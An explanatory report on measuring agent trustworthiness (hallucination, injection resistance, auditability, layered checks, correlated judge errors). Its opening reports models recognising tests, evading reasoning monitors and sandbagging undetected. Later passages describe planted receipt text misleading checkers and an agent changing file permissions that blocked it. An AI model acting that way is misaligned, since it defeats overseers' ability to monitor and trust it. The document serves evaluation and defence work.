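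OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. It uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test less meaningful. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

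According to OpenAI's results as thezvi quotes them, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He concludes that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, but signs that a model recognised a test don't show how much this changed its behaviour.

Replaying real tasks probably makes tests harder for a model to recognise, and monitoring deployed agents needs no artificial setting. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. An operator could count oversteps by the same definition in test runs and in a sample of comparable live work. If oversteps are clearly more frequent in live work, the test results are too optimistic, either because the model recognised the tests or because the tests left out situations that occur in real use.

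## How the five properties interact in one system

An operator who has tested each property separately still has to run all the controls together. The table compares the five properties and a sixth, scope adherence. A guarantee holds in every case it covers if its assumptions are true, a measured rate holds for inputs like the ones tested, and a procedure works only while people follow it.

| Property | Best available metric | Main control | Kind of assurance | Largest remaining gap |
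|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Unsupported claims ÷ claims checked, with the share of questions declined | Code looks up the source; a model or person compares it with the claim | Guarantee that the source exists, if the records are complete; measured rate for whether it supports the claim | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Injection resistance | Successful attacks ÷ attacks tried by adaptive attackers, with tasks completed | Planning kept apart from untrusted text, with policies in code | Guarantee for the tool calls that correct policies cover; measured rate for the model's own resistance | False content in an action the policies allow |
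| Tool predictability | Share of tasks on which every repeated and reworded run succeeds | Schemas, idempotency keys and a pinned configuration | Guarantee for the form of a call; measured rate for the choice of call | Valid calls based on wrong or incomplete data |
| Auditability | Share of independently counted actions that an outsider can reconstruct | A chained log that the agent can't reach | Guarantee against unnoticed edits, if the last fingerprint is safe elsewhere; procedure for the rest | Actions that the log never recorded |
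| Failure safety | Share of drills and practice restores that succeed | Least privilege, caps, delayed deletion and backups | Guarantee for caps; procedure for restores | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Scope adherence | Runs with an unauthorised action ÷ runs in which one would have helped | Narrow permissions and training | Guarantee for blocked actions; measured rate for the rest | Unauthorised use of permitted tools |

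In every row, the guarantee covers only what can be checked without interpreting meaning or intent. Code can establish whether a case number exists or someone edited a log entry, but not whether a court judgment supports an argument or what a customer meant to authorise.

A check written in ordinary code can still be weak. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text patterns designed to block dangerous agent actions. The patterns always produce the same result for the same text, but they missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection whose cases had helped developers fill gaps in the rules, and 52.9% in a collection from a field the rules did not target. Searching for dangerous-looking text is a crude way to judge meaning, because the same damage can be worded in many ways. A refund cap is much stronger because it depends only on the amount.

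The shop can sometimes move a decision from the model to code, where controls are stronger. For example, if customers pick their order from a list instead of describing it in the chat, code can identify the order without relying on the model's interpretation.

### Five filters on the refund assistant

Suppose the shop filters the customer's message, the uploaded receipt, the proposed tool call, the payment and the reply, and each filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests. If the filters' errors are independent, 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, of legitimate requests get through all five. The shop therefore blocks nearly 10% of legitimate requests, although testing any one filter alone would show an error rate of only 2%.

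A customer is blocked if any one filter raises an alarm, but an attack gets through only if every filter that could stop it fails. If all five filters looked for the same attack and each missed 20% of attempts, together they would miss only 0.03% if their errors were independent. If they always made the same mistakes, they would miss 20%, and would block only 2% of honest customers. Overlapping errors therefore reduce false alarms but greatly weaken protection, and a shop that relies only on customer feedback would notice only the drop in false alarms.

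### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 legitimate requests, so only about 1% of the requests it flags are attacks.

Catching the last attack would hardly change the filter's precision (the share of alarms that are right). Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about half. So would using the original filter only where attacks are more common, such as a group of high-value refunds in which one request in 100 is fraudulent. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions for this reason, and reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates.

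Published detector scores can hide the problem because test sets contain a much higher share of attacks than normal traffic does. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one injection detector's alarms were correct when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7.0% were correct at the same setting when one in a thousand was. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares detectors by how many injections they catch when they flag 1% of harmless inputs. This is a fairer test than average accuracy, but a 1% false alarm rate would still be too high for this shop.

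Citation checkers have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on references to scientific papers, some real and some with invented or incorrect details. It also tested several ways of combining a language model, GPT-5.1, with a program that looks up references by fixed rules. The last column applies each method's error rates to a set of references in which 2% are faulty.

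| Arrangement | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| The model decides whether to use the program | 98.0% | 47.0% | 4% |
| The program runs first and the model sees only undecided cases | 97.4% | 3.9% | 34% |

Both combinations use the same model and the same program, so the order of the checks accounts for most of the difference. When the program settles the clear cases, the model can't raise false alarms on them. Kim and colleagues built the program alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound. Even in the best arrangement, about two flags in three would be wrong, so a person would have to check each one before accusing anyone.

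### When the checks fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks assumes that they fail independently. Yang tested this on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The text patterns missed 13.4% of them and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%.

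Yang converts such results into a number of independent checks:

equivalent checks = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

For two judges this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a check. The patterns and one judge together were equivalent to about 2.1 checks.

A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the patterns' miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught two or three that each panel had failed to stop, if actions sent to a person count as not stopped. These results come from fixed collections of actions, so they don't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who knew both the patterns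 and the judge and looked for actions that get past both.

A checker and the model it checks share the most failures when they are copies of the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored them with fixed code. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another company did not reduce it further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, had found that models from the same developer share more errors. It also found more shared errors among accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

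Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to asking whether a passage supports a claim. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found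 a lower correlation of 0.21 in another panel, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 votes.

The best single model can do as well as a vote. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. The majority was wrong in one of 90 runs and the best model in none. They calculate that if the step that combines the votes failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle-ranked model. Nine chemicals are too few to rank voting against single models, but the calculation applies to any vote.

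According to *SAGE* (2026), if a common cause might defeat every layer in one case in 1,000, a joint miss rate below 0.1% cannot be proved, however many layers are added. For the refund assistant, that cause could be an outdated policy page that both the assistant and its checker read, or a receipt with planted text that misleads both. The shop gains more from a second check that uses different evidence, such as the order record, than from a second model that reads the same receipt.

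### Where improving one property weakens another

When the assistant abstains because it lacks support for a reply, it avoids a possible false statement but leaves the customer's request unfinished. The safeguard that made GPT-5 abstain more also lowered its accuracy. An operator who reports only the error rate will keep tightening the setting that controls abstention, so operators should also report the share of legitimate requests completed.

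Isolation has a similar drawback. CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but finished far fewer ordinary tasks. The loss should be smaller for the refund assistant, because most refunds follow the same few steps and a program can plan them without reading the receipt. A research assistant that must choose its next step based on what it has just read would lose much more.

Fixed behaviour conflicts with recovery from faults. An agent that always makes the same calls is easy to test, but it stops when one of its tools fails. An agent that tries other methods may finish the task, but it may also bypass a refusal that the operator intended. DeepSeek-V4, for example, finished far more tasks when Kaynar and colleagues let it change the file permissions that had blocked it. The harness can reduce this conflict by labelling errors. The assistant could then use a backup order database after "temporarily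 unavailable", but would have to stop and report after "not permitted".

Failing closed protects the shop but reduces availability, and the downtime adds up across checks. If each of five checks is unavailable 0.1% of the time and any outage stops refunds, independent outages would stop them for about 44 hours a year. If all five ran on the same server and it caused every outage, refunds would stop for only about nine hours. But if the checks fail open, an outage of the shared server would remove all their protection at once, so whether they should share a server depends on whether they fail open or closed.

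The conflict between detailed logs and privacy, which the Hugging Face investigation raised, has the same form.

### One change, several measurements

Researchers can see such trade-offs only if they change a control and measure more than the property it was meant to improve. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, using the small model Qwen3-8B and 24 scenarios with simulated tools. They marked all tool output as untrusted data and blocked risky messages and file changes as if a person had refused approval. Violations fell from four to one, and the agent refused no legitimate requests before or after these changes.

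The absence of refusals is encouraging but weak evidence of ordinary reliability. Only nine scenarios tested it, and zero failures in nine is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 28%. The researchers also added both controls at once, so the result doesn't show what either would do alone.

They then applied the same two controls to 13 other models on 100 scenarios. A severity-weighted failure score, where 0 is perfect, improved for all 13. It fell from 0.481 to 0 for GPT-oss-120B but only from 0.462 to 0.443 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's failures came from users directly asking it to disclose information or discriminate, which marking tool output does not prevent. Wrongly refused requests count little toward the score, so it would barely change if a model became somewhat less helpful.

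Some controls improve several properties. If the assistant's credential allows refunds only to the original payment method and only for the customer's own orders, planted text and mistakes can do less damage, and the assistant can't exceed those limits. If the credential belongs to that assistant alone, the log also shows which agent acted. Least privilege is therefore a good place to start, although a credential that is too narrow will block legitimate work.

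Other benefits are visible only because researchers measured each control's effect on useful work as well as on failures. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built reduced fabricated answers and raised the share of correct ones. The sanitizer in the AgentDojo comparison completed more user tasks than an undefended agent during attacks, but fewer when there were none. Whether the sanitizer makes the assistant more useful therefore depends on how often customers upload receipts that contain attacks.

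### The trouble with a single trust score

Averaging the properties into the single number buyers would like lets good results on easy tests hide bad ones elsewhere. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 100% for reliability, robustness and operational integrity (which includes coping with tool failures and limits), but 11% for social and ethical behaviour and 9% for safety, defined as respecting its permissions. Its plain average is 64%, even though it failed 20 of the 22 safety scenarios.

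Weighting failures by severity helps, but it can still give very different systems similar scores. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-oss-20B had severity-weighted scores of 0.407 and 0.418, but Llama passed every robustness test while GPT-oss-20B failed 40% of them, so the two would need different controls.

Pan and colleagues describe a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An assistant that loses $10 on 1% of requests and one that loses $1,000 on 0.01% both cost an average of 10 cents per request. A large retailer might treat them as equal, but a small shop that couldn't absorb several $1,000 losses in a week would not. Rare, severe losses are also the hardest to estimate. In a test of 1,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that the second assistant's fault would never appear.

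The opposite approach scores a system by its weakest property, consistent with NIST's warning that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-70B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-80B would all get 14%, their safety score, even though their robustness scores were 100%, 60% and 45%, respectively. The rule also doesn't account for what the system is used for. Poor control over payments disqualifies a refund assistant but hardly matters for an assistant that can only quote a public policy page.

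Qi and colleagues suggest calling one system better than another only if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. By this rule, GLM-5 beats Mistral-Large-2 but not Llama-3.1-8B. GLM-5 had the best overall score of the 13 models, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on robustness. That difference was two scenarios out of 20, so chance could explain it.

Setting a separate threshold for each property is probably the most practical approach for the shop. It can rule out any system that misses a threshold, then choose among the rest on cost or helpfulness. The thresholds should depend on what the assistant is allowed to do, which a general leaderboard can't account for.

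### Whether the metrics measure the properties

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in their definitions of what was being measured, their choice of tasks and their scoring. Each of these weaknesses can change a conclusion about trustworthiness.

The way a failure is defined can change which product looks best. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of citation checkers changed depending on whether a real paper cited with wrong details counted as a hallucination. A court looking for invented cases and a publisher cleaning up reference lists could reasonably choose different checkers based on the same data.

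Scoring rules can matter as much. Some of Yang's judges referred doubtful actions to a person. Counting a referral as a catch instead of a miss reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that made the most referrals. Which way of counting is right depends on whether someone is available to review the referrals and how carefully they do it. A referral to Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, would have been close to a miss.

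The choice of tasks in benchmarks leaves whole areas untested. Qi and colleagues used their own judgement to rate seven well-known benchmarks, including AgentDojo, against eight aspects of real use. None covered social context, such as a user applying emotional pressure, and only two partly covered how serious a failure's consequences would be.

The metrics for the five properties can mislead in similar ways. As earlier examples showed, a weak agent can look resistant to attack, and an agent that always fails can look consistent. A hallucination test on trivia may also be a poor guide to how often an assistant hallucinates when it answers from a policy page.

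An operator can check a metric by changing the system in a known way and seeing whether the score responds as expected. Deleting a tenth of the log entries should lower the auditability score by about a tenth. Replacing the model with a weaker one that has no extra protection should not improve the injection score. If it does, the score partly measures the model's ability to carry out planted instructions, and the operator should also record how often the agent tried to obey them.

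### How other frameworks divide the field

Recent frameworks use many of the same terms but set different boundaries between them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) is for engineers of power grids, vehicles and communication networks. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework for managing trust, risk and security in organisations so that it applies to systems in which several agents work together.

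| Framework | Main divisions | Where auditability belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Safety and robustness; alignment and oversight; transparency and auditability; privacy and data governance; compliance | With transparency |
| Al-Refai and colleagues | Safety and constraint satisfaction; robustness and reliability; transparency and interpretability; accountability and auditability; privacy and security | With accountability, separate from transparency |
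| Raza and colleagues | Explainability; management of models over their lifetime; security; privacy; governance | Under governance |
| Qi and colleagues | Reliability; robustness; safety; social and ethical alignment; operational integrity | Under operational integrity |
| Pan and colleagues | Consistency; robustness; predictability; safety; recoverability; governability | Under governability |

How auditability is classified affects who is responsible for it. If it is grouped with transparency, people may ask for explanations instead, which a model will readily produce whether or not they are accurate. Al-Refai and colleagues avoid this by separating explanations of an agent's behaviour from the records that let others reconstruct it. That separation is consistent with the evidence from the Hugging Face investigation, where even a complete list of actions could not have established the motive.

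Only Qi and colleagues include fairness among their main divisions, as part of social and ethical alignment. Only Pan and colleagues make recovery from failure a separate dimension, which suits agents that can delete databases. None of the five makes hallucination a main division. For example, Qi and colleagues count invented tool calls as a reliability failure, and Syed and colleagues list fabricated citations under transparency.

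The same word can also cover different failures. Syed and colleagues include prompt injection in "safety", but Qi and colleagues put it under robustness and use "safety" mainly for staying within permissions, which is closer to scope adherence. A supplier could therefore report a high safety score under one framework for an assistant that would score low under the other. A buyer who asks for the failure event and the denominator behind each score can compare the two without choosing a framework.
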